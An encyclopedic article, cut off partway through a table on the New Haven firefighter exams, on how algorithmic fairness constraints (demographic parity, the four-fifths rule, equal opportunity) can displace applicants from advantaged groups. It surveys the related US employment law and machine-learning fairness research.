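# Reverse discrimination and algorithmic fairness: when fairness constraints turn away qualified members of advantaged groups

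## What a fairness constraint does to a selection, and what reverse discrimination means

A fairness constraint is a mathematical condition that limits how far an algorithm's decisions may differ between groups, such as races or sexes. Employers, lenders and universities can impose one when they use a statistical model to help choose among applicants. If the number of places is fixed, an extra place for one group means one fewer for another, so some people the model would otherwise have selected are turned away. Critics call this reverse discrimination, and regard it as ordinary discrimination against members of the better-placed group. Defenders answer that the constraint corrects a selection that was unfair to begin with, or that a limited preference is justified.

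Computer scientists and lawyers came to this dispute separately. Computer scientists define fairness through selection rates and error rates, while American lawyers ask why an employer made a decision and whether the employer can justify its effects. Part of the dispute is about what words mean, especially "qualified".

### From scores to selections

A scoring model is built from records of past cases. An employer might have test results, schooling and work history for several thousand former recruits, along with whether each one did the job well. A training procedure searches for the formula that best predicts job performance from the other information. The employer then uses the formula to give each new applicant a score, typically an estimate of the probability that they would do the job well.

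To turn scores into decisions, the employer needs a cut-off. A lender with plenty of money can set it at the point where loans stop being profitable, but an employer with 100 vacancies has to set it at the hundredth-highest score. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the employer cares only about the number of good recruits, no other policy based on the same information does better than hiring the highest scorers.

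Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 places, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. In group A, 240 people (40%) would do the job well, and in group B, 80 people (20%) would, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A model with no fairness constraint applies the same cut-off to everyone and selects 80 people from A and 20 from B. Group A is advantaged only in the sense that this model selects it at a higher rate (13.3%, against 5% for B), whether or not it deserves that lead.

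To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that 90% of the people the employer selects from either group do well, whichever rule it follows. The employer therefore always gets 90 good recruits. In practice, it would probably get slightly fewer under a constraint, because a constraint replaces people just above the cut-off with people just below it, who are somewhat less likely to do well than the selected group as a whole.

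On this assumption, 72 of the 80 people selected from A do well, and 18 of the 20 from B. The common cut-off, without any fairness constraint, has turned away 168 capable members of A and 62 capable members of B. With 320 capable applicants for 100 places, any selection would turn most of them away.

An employer that deletes race and sex from its records does little to stay out of the argument. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features can stand in for the missing ones. A postcode, a school and a first name may each reveal little about a person's race but a good deal together, so a model can infer race from them when race is useful for prediction.

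### Three constraints on the same 1,000 people

**Demographic parity** holds when every group has the same selection rate:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

Here P(selected | A) is the probability that a member of A gets a place. If the employer takes *a* people from A and *b* from B, parity requires *a*/600 = *b*/400, and filling the 100 places requires *a* + *b* = 100. The only solution is 60 from A and 40 from B. Twenty members of A who met the common cut-off now miss out. They are displaced applicants, meaning people whom the unconstrained model selects and the constrained one does not.

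**The four-fifths rule** comes from American employment regulation and is looser. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally take it as evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest. As a constraint, with A the higher group, it becomes:

P(selected | B) / P(selected | A) ≥ 0.8

Raghavan and Kim (2026) illustrate the four-fifths rule with a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 74%, below the required 80%, so the selection fails. The common cut-off in the example falls much further short. It selects 5% of B and 13.3% of A, a ratio of 37.5%. To pass, the employer can take at most 65 people from A and 35 from B, which gives a ratio of 81%, whereas 66 and 34 would give 77%. This displaces 15 members of A who would have been selected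 under the common cut-off.

**Equal opportunity** looks only at people who would succeed. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it with loans in mind: among borrowers who would repay, each group should have the same chance of getting the loan, and the rule imposes no condition on those who would default. In symbols:

P(selected | A, would succeed) = P(selected | B, would succeed)

The common cut-off breaks this rule too, since it selects 72 of the 240 capable members of A (30%) and 18 of the 80 capable members of B (22.5%). Equal rates require 0.9*a*/240 = 0.9*b*/80, so *a* must be three times *b*. The employer therefore selects 75 members of A and 25 of B, which displaces five members of A.

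| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's rate as a share of A's | Capable members of A selected | Capable members of B selected | Displaced from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 80 | 20 | 37.5% | 30% | 22.5% | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 75 | 25 | 50% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 5 |
| Four-fifths rule | 65 | 35 | 81% | 24.4% | 39.4% | 15 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | 40 | 100% | 22.5% | 45% | 20 |

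The applicants are the same in every row, but the number displaced ranges from zero to 20 depending on which definition of fairness the employer picks. The definitions also conflict. A selection that satisfies equal opportunity still fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. Demographic parity satisfies that rule, but it gives a capable member of B twice the chance of being selected that a capable member of A has, which is close to what critics mean by a double standard.

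Hardt and colleagues raised a related objection to demographic parity, that it allows a firm to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other as long as the percentages match. It can also rule out a perfect predictor. If the example had 320 places and a model that never erred, the model would pick all 240 capable people in A and all 80 in B. Parity would require 192 from A and 128 from B, so 48 capable members of A would lose their places to 48 members of B who cannot do the job.

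The objection is much weaker when there are only 100 places. Parity requires 40 people from B, and B contains 80 who would do well, so with a good enough score, every place could go to someone capable. A constraint displaces capable people only because places are scarce, but scarcity also leaves capable people in the other group who can take those places.

Engineers can impose any of these conditions at three points. They can change the training data, for instance by transforming the records so they no longer carry information about group membership, and then train a model as usual. They can build the condition into training, to search for the most accurate formula that keeps the gap between groups small. This tends to lose the least accuracy, but requires access to the data and the whole training process. Or they can leave the model alone and adjust how its scores are used.

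Hardt and colleagues' method takes a model's finished scores and sets different cut-offs for different groups. In the example, the employer would raise the cut-off for A until 75 people pass and lower the cut-off for B until 25 do. The method needs only each person's score and group, plus statistics on how scores, groups and outcomes are related, so an employer can use it even with a model it bought from a vendor and cannot inspect.

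The same number of people may be displaced at whichever stage engineers apply the constraint, but the use of group membership is more visible at some stages than at others. Under separate cut-offs, two applicants with identical scores can get different answers because they belong to different groups. A model trained to meet the constraint can apply one formula and one cut-off to everybody, although its builders used group data during training. How much this difference should count is both a legal and a moral question.

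### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law has two main doctrines, and in employment both rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. It is intentional, and it is what most people mean by discrimination. Employers seldom admit to it, so courts have developed indirect ways of proving it. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes one. The rejected applicant first shows that they belong to a protected class, were qualified, and did not get the position, and that it stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for the decision. The applicant wins by proving that the reason is a pretext.

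Disparate impact concerns practices that are neutral on their face, and the doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII also forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

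The purpose of the *Griggs* doctrine is disputed. The company introduced its test on the day Title VII took effect, so the doctrine can easily be read as a way to catch well-hidden discriminatory intent. But the Court also traced the gap in test results to unequal schooling, which suggests a broader aim of removing barriers that past injustice had made higher for some people than for others.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to much of the doctrine, sets out the three steps of a case:

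1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, a phrase that the statute leaves undefined.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

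Members of B could bring such a case against the common cut-off by pointing to the 37.5% ratio. The employer would answer with evidence that its score predicts performance. The members of B would then have to find another model that serves the employer equally well and narrows the gap. A model trained under a fairness constraint is an obvious candidate. But an employer that adopts one because of the gap between the groups may face a disparate-treatment claim from members of A, much as New Haven did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) after it discarded a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best.

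The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb for the first of these steps, though Raghavan and Kim observe that computer scientists often cite it as a measure of whether a tool complies with the law. The ratio alone cannot determine compliance, because a selection with a ratio of 60% can be lawful if the employer justifies it, and a ratio of 85% gives no protection against a claim of disparate treatment. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), the law professor Thomas Nachbar argued more generally that legal rules limit how an organisation may pursue its goals rather than setting a fairness score to maximise, and that unequal outcomes are in general legally irrelevant without an inquiry into purpose.

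The rule's official standing is also weakening. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and courts have often followed, though they aren't bound to. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has moved to rescind its interpretive rules under the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. None of this repeals Title VII. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised employers in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the office's opinion lacks the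 force of law and that they can still face liability for disparate impact.

### Who speaks of reverse discrimination

Reverse discrimination is the critics' name for disparate treatment of people in an advantaged or majority group. The phrase became common in American arguments over affirmative action in the 1970s, and critics of fairness constraints have since applied it to algorithms. The law does not treat it as a separate wrong. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected an extra burden that several appeals courts had placed on majority-group plaintiffs, and held that Title VII gives every individual the same protection. A white applicant who proves they were denied a job because of their race has therefore proved disparate treatment.

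Some of the people who complain most strongly therefore don't need the word "reverse", which may suggest a lesser or stranger kind of wrong. The Office of Legal Counsel writes of intentional discrimination against members of the group whose numbers an employer reduces. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, has urged white men to come forward with discrimination complaints. In July 2026 her commission voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex. Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, voted against the proposal and said it would cripple the commission's ability to protect workers.

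People who defend group-conscious measures tend to object to the word "discrimination". They say that shutting out a group because one despises it is different from adjusting a selection that already disadvantages a group, and that calling both "discrimination" settles the moral question by choice of words. Several law professors once drew a similar distinction, holding that white men could not bring disparate-impact claims. In 1981 the US Commission on Civil Rights wrote that disparate-impact doctrine, given its purposes, "cannot sensibly be applied to white males". The Office of Legal Counsel rejects this view. It reads *Ames* as pointing towards equal treatment of majority groups in disparate-impact claims too, though it concedes that the case dealt only with disparate treatment.

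"Displaced applicant" is the more neutral term for someone who would have had a place under one model but has none under another. Whether that person has suffered discrimination depends on why and how the employer changed the model, and on whether the first model gave them any claim to the place.

### Three meanings of "qualified"

Critics say that fairness constraints turn away qualified people, and defenders reply that everyone who gets a place is qualified. Both can be right, because "qualified" can mean at least three things.

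"Qualified" can mean meeting a minimum standard. An electrician needs a licence, and anyone who holds one is qualified to apply. At the start of a disparate-treatment case, a plaintiff shows that they were qualified in roughly this sense and need not show that they were the best candidate. If the job in the example requires a certificate and all 1,000 applicants have it, every rule in the table turns away 900 qualified people.

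"Qualified" can mean higher-scored than another applicant. If the employer uses separate cut-offs to reach demographic parity, each of the 20 displaced members of A has a higher score than each of the 20 members of B who replace them. Critics who say that a *more* qualified applicant lost out are usually referring to this difference in scores. The difference matters as much as they think only if the score ranks people correctly across the two groups.

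"Qualified" can also mean likely to succeed. On the 90% assumption, 18 of the 20 people whom parity displaces would have done the job well, and so would 18 of the 20 who replace them. With realistic margins both figures would be lower, probably more so for the replacements. The employer knows only probabilities, so nobody can say which 18 would have succeeded. A displaced applicant who claims they would have done well is very likely right but cannot prove it.

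Whether a constraint "rejects the qualified to admit the unqualified" therefore depends on what "qualified" means. If it means holding the certificate, the accusation is false, since the replacements hold it too. If it means likely to succeed, the accusation is right about most of the displaced applicants but wrong about most of their replacements. It is fully accurate only if "unqualified" means lower-scored, which is an odd use of the word for people nine in ten of whom would do the job well. Defenders reply that the person who got the place also met the minimum, but that doesn't answer a displaced applicant's complaint about having ranked higher.

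## How machine-learning researchers have defined and tried to avoid reverse discrimination

Research on fair classifiers began around 2009, according to computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė's research page, *Ethics, transparency and accountability of AI*. The early methods aimed at demographic parity. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders argued in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011) that this target was often wrong and that methods which met it discriminated against men. They called this reverse discrimination and proposed a way to measure it.

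### Explainable gaps and bad ones

Their main example is a fictitious university with two programmes, to which 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply. Medicine accepts 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, whatever their sex, but 800 of the women choose medicine and 800 of the men choose computer science. The university therefore accepts 240 women (24%) and 360 men (36%) without treating anyone differently because of sex. Something similar happened at Berkeley in 1973, where graduate departments admitted 44% of men and 35% of women. The figures by department showed a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into.

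Suppose the fictitious university now decides to accept 30% of each sex. If it shifts its acceptance rates by the same amount in both programmes, it must accept 26% of women and 14% of men in medicine, and 46% of women and 34% of men in computer science. A man's chance is then 12 percentage points lower than a woman's in the same programme.

To separate this kind of gap from ordinary discrimination, Žliobaitė and colleagues split the total difference in two:

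D_all = D_expl + D_bad

D_all is the men's acceptance rate minus the women's. D_expl is the gap that would remain if each programme treated the sexes alike, and D_bad is the rest. They calculate the explainable part as

D_expl = Σ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P*(accepted | e)

The sum runs over the programmes *e*. P(e | men) is the share of men who apply to a programme, and P*(accepted | e) is the acceptance rate the programme should have applied to all applicants.

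In another version of the example, the university favours men. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, 19% of women and 41% of men get in, so D_all is 22 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues take the midpoint in each programme, 20% and 40%, as the correct acceptance rate. The explainable part of the gap is then (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4, or 12 points. The other 10 points are bad discrimination, so a method that closed the whole gap would overcorrect by 12 points.

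The choice of the midpoint matters because a model that took the programmes' actual overall acceptance rates, 17% and 43%, as correct would carry the old bias forward. Medicine's rate is so low partly because it marked down its many female applicants. The midpoint follows from assuming that someone scored every applicant fairly, then added a fixed bonus for men and subtracted the same amount for women. Bias of that kind changes decisions only near the cut-off.

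Their repair, "local massaging", therefore also targets applicants near the cut-off. It ranks men and women separately within each programme and relabels those closest to the cut-off in the historical records. In this example, it would relabel 50 rejected women as accepted and 50 accepted men as rejected, and an ordinary model would then learn from the altered records. The researchers tried it on Adult, a public set of American census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. It brought bad discrimination close to zero for nearly every explanatory attribute they tested, and accuracy fell by 5% at most. Massaging the records without regard to any explanation overcorrected, most clearly when marital status was treated as an explanation. The local methods did less well on Dutch census data.

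All of this depends on which attributes may count as explanations, which Žliobaitė and colleagues leave to the law or to experts in the field. They admit that the choice can go wrong. An attribute called "relationship" explains much of the income gap in the Adult dataset, but its values include "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. They consider working hours a valid reason for a difference in pay, since women in the data work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. Someone who thinks women work fewer paid hours because of unequal duties at home would count at least part of that difference in pay as bad. Whether a man who loses out has suffered reverse discrimination depends on how this disagreement is resolved, and it cannot be resolved with the formula.

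The distinction resembles one in law. *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015) links explainable discrimination to genuine occupational requirements and business necessity, the employer's defence in a disparate-impact case. The idea has held up better than the technique, local massaging. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) divided the Adult dataset into 376 subpopulations and found that 97 still showed discrimination after local massaging.

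*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), which many later researchers drew on, repeats the working-hours example and describes reverse discrimination as "equally harmful and undesirable". In this line of research, the displaced applicant is a man who has been wronged because he was treated worse than a woman who applied to the same programme or worked the same hours.

### Similar people, and fair affirmative action

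Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, began with pairs of individuals. Their rule is that people who are similar for the purpose at hand should receive similar treatment:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task, from 0 to 1, and M(x) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible decisions about person *x*. D is the distance between two such sets. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. The scheme uses probabilities because a firm cut-off would give opposite decisions to nearly identical people on either side of it. The measure d has to come from outside the system, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and Dwork and colleagues want it to be public. They concede that finding it is among the hardest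 parts of their scheme.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) rejects demographic parity as a sufficient definition of fairness because a hostile firm can satisfy it. The firm could interview the required share of minority candidates, deliberately choose weak ones, and cite their failure as a reason not to interview minority candidates in future. The paper also describes "reverse tokenism", in which a firm rejects a strong majority candidate so that it can point to that person when a minority candidate complains. Its rule that similar candidates must be treated similarly prevents this, because the strong candidate must get much the same chance as other strong candidates. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) adds that reverse tokenism would be a poor defence to a disparate-impact claim, because the firm would have to reject many qualified majority candidates to even out the rates.

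However, similarity and parity can conflict. In a population of 1,000 with the proportions that Dwork and colleagues use, 90 of the 100 minority members have weak credit and ten have good credit. Of the 900 majority members, 90 have weak credit and 810 have good credit. A lender wants to show its better loan offer to people with good credit. Parity requires it to show that offer to both groups equally often, so most minority members with weak credit must see it. By the similarity rule, majority members with weak credit must then see it about as often. Everyone ends up with nearly the same chance of seeing the offer, and the lender can hardly use credit records.

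For such cases, Dwork and colleagues devised a separate procedure they call "fair affirmative action". It keeps parity but applies the similarity rule only within each group, not between groups. The system first matches each minority member to a spread of majority members, keeping the matches as close as possible while covering the majority evenly. It then works out fair treatment for the majority alone and gives each minority member the average treatment of their matches.

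In the example, the ten minority members with good credit are matched with majority members with good credit. The other 90 have to be matched with the rest of the majority, most of whom also have good credit. If the lender shows the better offer to every majority member with good credit and to no one else in that group, both groups see the offer 90% of the time, but a minority member with weak credit sees it with a probability of 8/9, while a majority member with the same weak credit never sees it.

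So under parity, two similar people in different groups are no longer guaranteed similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues prove that similar people are still treated similarly on average, up to an error that depends on how different the people matched by the procedure are, but a particular pair can fare very differently. Nobody loses an offer here, because the lender can make more of them. If it could make only 820, the number of people with good credit, equal rates would give 82 offers to the minority and 738 to the majority, displacing 72 majority members with good credit.

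"Fairness Through Awareness" calls it preferential treatment when a minority member gets a better offer than a similar majority member. It tries to keep such departures from equal treatment as small as possible, which treats them as a real loss to individuals. But it also offers a way to deny that treatment was unequal. According to one philosophy behind affirmative action, the paper's measure of similarity between people, d, misses "potential that may be undeveloped because of unequal access to resources". On that view, the strongest minority members resemble the strongest majority members, whatever their records show, and d should change accordingly. Under the new measure, a majority member with weak credit would not count as similar to the minority member who saw a better credit offer, and so would have no complaint.

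### Keeping the protected attribute out of the decision

In *Fairness Constraints* (2017, first circulated in 2015), Zafar, Valera and colleagues drew on American legal doctrine and wanted a model that avoided both disparate treatment and disparate impact. They wrote that using someone's race or sex to make a decision would be disparate treatment and "may also lead to reverse discrimination", for which they cited *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Their model therefore uses the protected attribute during training but not when making decisions.

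The models they studied draw a boundary through the data and select everyone on one side of it. The obvious constraint would be a minimum ratio between the groups' selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule. But that ratio changes only when somebody crosses the boundary, so a training procedure that improves a model by small steps gets little guidance from it. Zafar and colleagues put a limit on a covariance in its place:

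−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

In this formula, N is the number of people in the training data. For person *i*, zᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on their group, and d(xᵢ) is their distance from the boundary, positive on the side the model selects. z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and c is the amount of unevenness allowed.

With two groups, the sum equals the difference between their average distances multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. If 60% of applicants belong to one group and 40% to the other, and their averages differ by 1, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24. Setting c to zero forces the averages to match. Groups with equal averages can still have different selection rates, and the researchers acknowledge that they observed the link between the two in experiments but did not derive it.

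A different version is meant to reflect business necessity. It reverses the problem and looks for the smallest covariance that keeps the model accurate enough:

minimise |covariance|, subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

L is the model's error on the training data, θ* is the best unconstrained model, and γ is the extra error the employer will accept, as a fraction of the best model's error. With γ at 0.05, the method picks the model that is most even across groups from all those whose error is at most 5% greater than the best model's. This is close to a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

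The same formula can protect individuals. If the limit on error applies to each person separately and γ is zero for someone the original model accepted, training cannot lower that person's estimated chance of acceptance. Zafar and colleagues used this to protect members of the advantaged group. Their model accepted more people from both groups, but it was less accurate than the version without this protection at the same ratio of selection rates. An employer with 100 vacancies could not use the method this way, because it avoids displacing people by accepting more applicants.

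The researchers developed these versions after seeing whose classifications the basic constraint changed. On the Adult dataset, it moved men out of the selected class and women into it. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, it closed the gap only by dropping members of the advantaged group whom the unconstrained model had picked as likely customers. The researchers considered this a problem because a bank wants to find new customers without losing the ones it has. They discuss displaced applicants first as a legal risk and then as lost business, but do not discuss whether those applicants have a grievance of their own.

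### The case for open thresholds

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that using the protected attribute only in training can bring back the different treatment it is supposed to avoid. If the remaining features reveal a person's sex exactly, a flexible enough model can infer it and make the same decisions, with the same double standard, as if sex were an input. They see no reason for the law to be less suspicious of such a model than of one given sex directly. They also warn of a perverse incentive to collect features that predict group membership but have nothing to do with the job, since these features make a training-only method work better.

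More often, the other features only partly reveal group membership, and the model then favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. To show this, the researchers simulated 2,000 job applicants with two features, work experience and hair length. Past hiring had depended on experience alone. Women averaged five years of experience and men 11, and women had longer hair. An unconstrained model was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the men's rate. Zafar and colleagues' constraint raised women's rate to 105% of men's, but it did so by making the model favour long hair, and accuracy fell to 74%. The constrained model rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and accepted some long-haired men whose experience would not have got them the job.

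Open thresholds, with a separate cut-off for each group, avoid this. Suppose an employer has to narrow a gap in selection rates between men and women and knows each applicant's true probability of success. The employer loses the least accuracy by rejecting the selected man with the lowest probability and accepting the rejected woman with the highest. Repeating these two steps until the gap is small enough produces one cut-off for men and another for women. Any other model that selects the same number from each group must pass over someone for a less promising member of the same group, so it cannot be more accurate. The result also holds when the number of places is fixed.

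Lipton and colleagues then used records of about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. The university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers added bias artificially by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained on these records admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. Zafar and colleagues' method raised this to at most 77.6%. It turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other characteristics looked typical of men. At the same accuracy, separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3%, only slightly higher, but they could also reach about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

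The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table shows one group's selection rate as a percentage of the other's, so 100% means equal rates.

| Dataset (protected attribute) | No constraint | Zafar and colleagues' method | Separate cut-offs at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Bank marketing (marital status) | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
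| Credit default (sex) | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employees leaving (marital status) | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customers leaving (marital status) | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

The theorem is more reliable than these figures. Zafar and colleagues reported that their method reached parity in training on the same income data, but here it appears to achieve nothing, so some of the difference probably comes from how each team ran it. Lipton and colleagues say that the method is an approximation and that they did not aim to beat it. The theorem, however, assumes that the employer knows everyone's true probability, and a model estimates something else when past decisions were biased.

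*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) contains a related result about explanatory attributes. Suppose a test score depends partly on an accepted explanation, such as choice of programme, and partly on sex directly. A model can subtract the direct effect of sex and keep the rest of the score only if it is given each applicant's sex. Otherwise it has to ignore the score, and so loses the legitimate information too. Separating Žliobaitė and colleagues' two kinds of gap may therefore require the attribute that Zafar and colleagues wanted to keep out of the decision.

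Lipton and colleagues mainly describe harm to women, specifically the short-haired applicants and the five rejected students. The other 38 students who lost their places were men. In the mathematics, a displaced man counts as a loss of accuracy, which the method limits by choosing the men least likely to succeed. Lipton and colleagues do not think that settles the moral question. They write that in some settings open preference "may be viewed as itself a form of discrimination", and they mention Asian students in American higher education, who are both over-represented and discriminated against.

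### Fairness within groups

Other researchers have studied how a fairness constraint affects people within the same group. In *Within-Group Fairness*, Kim, Yu and Kim (2023) imagine two women applying to a college. The unconstrained model accepts only the second, but after the college adds a fairness constraint, the model accepts only the first. The second woman can reasonably complain, because the constraint was supposed to help women and she lost her place to another woman. Kim and colleagues' condition for demographic parity allows members of the advantaged group to lose positive decisions but hardly ever to gain them, and the reverse for the disadvantaged group.

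On the Adult dataset, an ordinary parity constraint took a positive decision away from 945 members of the advantaged group and gave one to 86 others in it. In the disadvantaged group, 350 people gained a positive decision and 13 lost one. Kim and colleagues count the 86 and the 13 as signs of unfairness, but not the 945. When they added their own condition, those 99 changes fell to 46 and accuracy rose from 83.7% to 83.9%. However, the number of advantaged people who lost a positive decision rose to 1,178, and the number of disadvantaged people who gained one fell to 224. The condition gives a displaced applicant some assurance that the place did not go to a lower-ranked member of the same group, but it still allows the place to go to someone in the other group, which is the usual complaint of reverse discrimination.

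Whether a constraint should preserve the order within each group depends on how the bias arose. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, give an example in which biased records lower every woman's score to 90% of what it should be. A cut-off of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women fully corrects this. They prove that reordering people within a group makes sense only if the biased scores rank some of its members wrongly. Otherwise, separate cut-offs are enough. The fixed bonus and penalty that Calders and his co-authors assumed in 2011 would leave the order within each sex intact. Kim and colleagues also assume that the order within each group is right, though they say the point needs more debate.

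Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, explain how a bias in favour of men can also distort the ranking among men. For example, a model that screens CVs may favour men. If one man writes about himself in the third person and another in the first, the model can detect the first man's gender more easily because he repeatedly uses "he", and it scores him higher. The second man's score is too low because of the bias in favour of men, and a fair correction could move him above the first. If the first man then loses his place, he loses an advantage that the bias gave him. Favier and Calders conclude that researchers must either model bias of this complexity or accept that many of their elaborate methods are superfluous.

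Goethals and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers compare fairness methods. On the Adult dataset, where 23.9% of people are high earners, one method gave a positive decision to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%. A method like the first rejects nearly everyone, and comparing accuracy alone does not distinguish this from shifting positive decisions between groups.

### Recent work, and a reading from anti-discrimination law

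*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) sets hard limits on unfairness during training, where many earlier methods only penalised it. Its general formula lets the prediction depend on the protected attribute. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025), a paper on ranking candidates, acknowledges that group fairness seeks fair treatment of groups "even if this results in treating individuals with similar qualifications differently".

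*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tests whether methods for reducing bias avoid raising any group's error rate. This requirement guards against methods that make groups equal by serving everyone worse. It doesn't protect individual applicants, because a group's error rate stays the same if the model starts rejecting one qualified member and starts accepting another.

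*Privilege Scores* (2025) questions the baseline by comparing a model's output for a person in the real world with the output in a "fair world", where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. By this measure, a displaced applicant may have lost only the part of a score that came from belonging to the advantaged group. Nobody can observe the fair world, so any estimate of that part depends on the causal assumptions used to construct that world.

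Keswani and Celis (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, interpret the whole field using two ideas from American legal scholarship. Under anti-classification, a person's race or sex should make no difference to a decision. Under anti-subordination, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking race or sex into account. They place demographic parity and equal opportunity under anti-classification. This is unusual, and they note that other researchers treat parity as a separate goal because achieving it often requires treating groups differently. They include parity because they think it still reflects an individualistic ideal, in which outcomes depend on merit and not on group membership.

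Žliobaitė and colleagues had worried that equal selection rates go too far, but Keswani and Celis think they may not go far enough. A bank that approves equal shares of each group may lend to people who then default, which damages the credit records of the group it meant to help. Applicants from disadvantaged groups may also have to do more to improve their chances next time, and Keswani and Celis found in an earlier study that selecting these groups at a higher rate than the majority could even out that difference. They conclude that preferential treatment is sometimes necessary, and leave aside whether it is legal. They say little about the applicants it would displace, except that ignoring race or sex risks overlooking privileges that advantaged groups have built up over generations.

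## The case that fairness constraints discriminate against qualified applicants

Critics of fairness constraints argue that American employment law already forbids much of the preferential treatment that Keswani and Celis think is sometimes necessary, because the law protects individual applicants rather than each group's share of jobs.

Title VII bars employers from refusing to hire "any individual" because of that individual's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co.* (1976), two white employees complained that their employer had dismissed them for stealing cargo but kept a Black colleague accused of the same theft. The Supreme Court held that Title VII protects white people on the same terms as Black people.

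An employer also cannot make up for wronging one person by treating that person's group well. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency had used a written exam that Black employees failed more often than white ones, then promoted so many of the Black employees who passed that Black candidates did better overall. The Court still allowed those who had failed to sue. Critics apply the same reasoning to fairness constraints. In the earlier example, an employer that takes 60 people from group A and 40 from group B selects 10% of each, but by this reasoning the equal rates don't make up for denying a member of A a place because of race.

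### The New Haven firefighters

The court case closest to a fairness constraint is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The consulting firm that wrote the exams had interviewed officers and ridden along with them, deliberately including extra minority firefighters. It drew the written questions from training manuals the fire chief had approved. The city's contract with the firefighters' union required the written exam to count for 60% of the score and an oral exam for 40%. Under the city charter, each vacancy had to go to one of the three highest scorers remaining.

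| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Share of white pass rate | In line for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant (8 vacancies) | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 100% | 10 |
| | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 54% | 0 |
| | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 34% | 0 |
| Captain (7 vacancies) | White | 25 | 16 | 64% | 100% | 7 |
| | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 59% | 0 |
| | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 59% | 2 |

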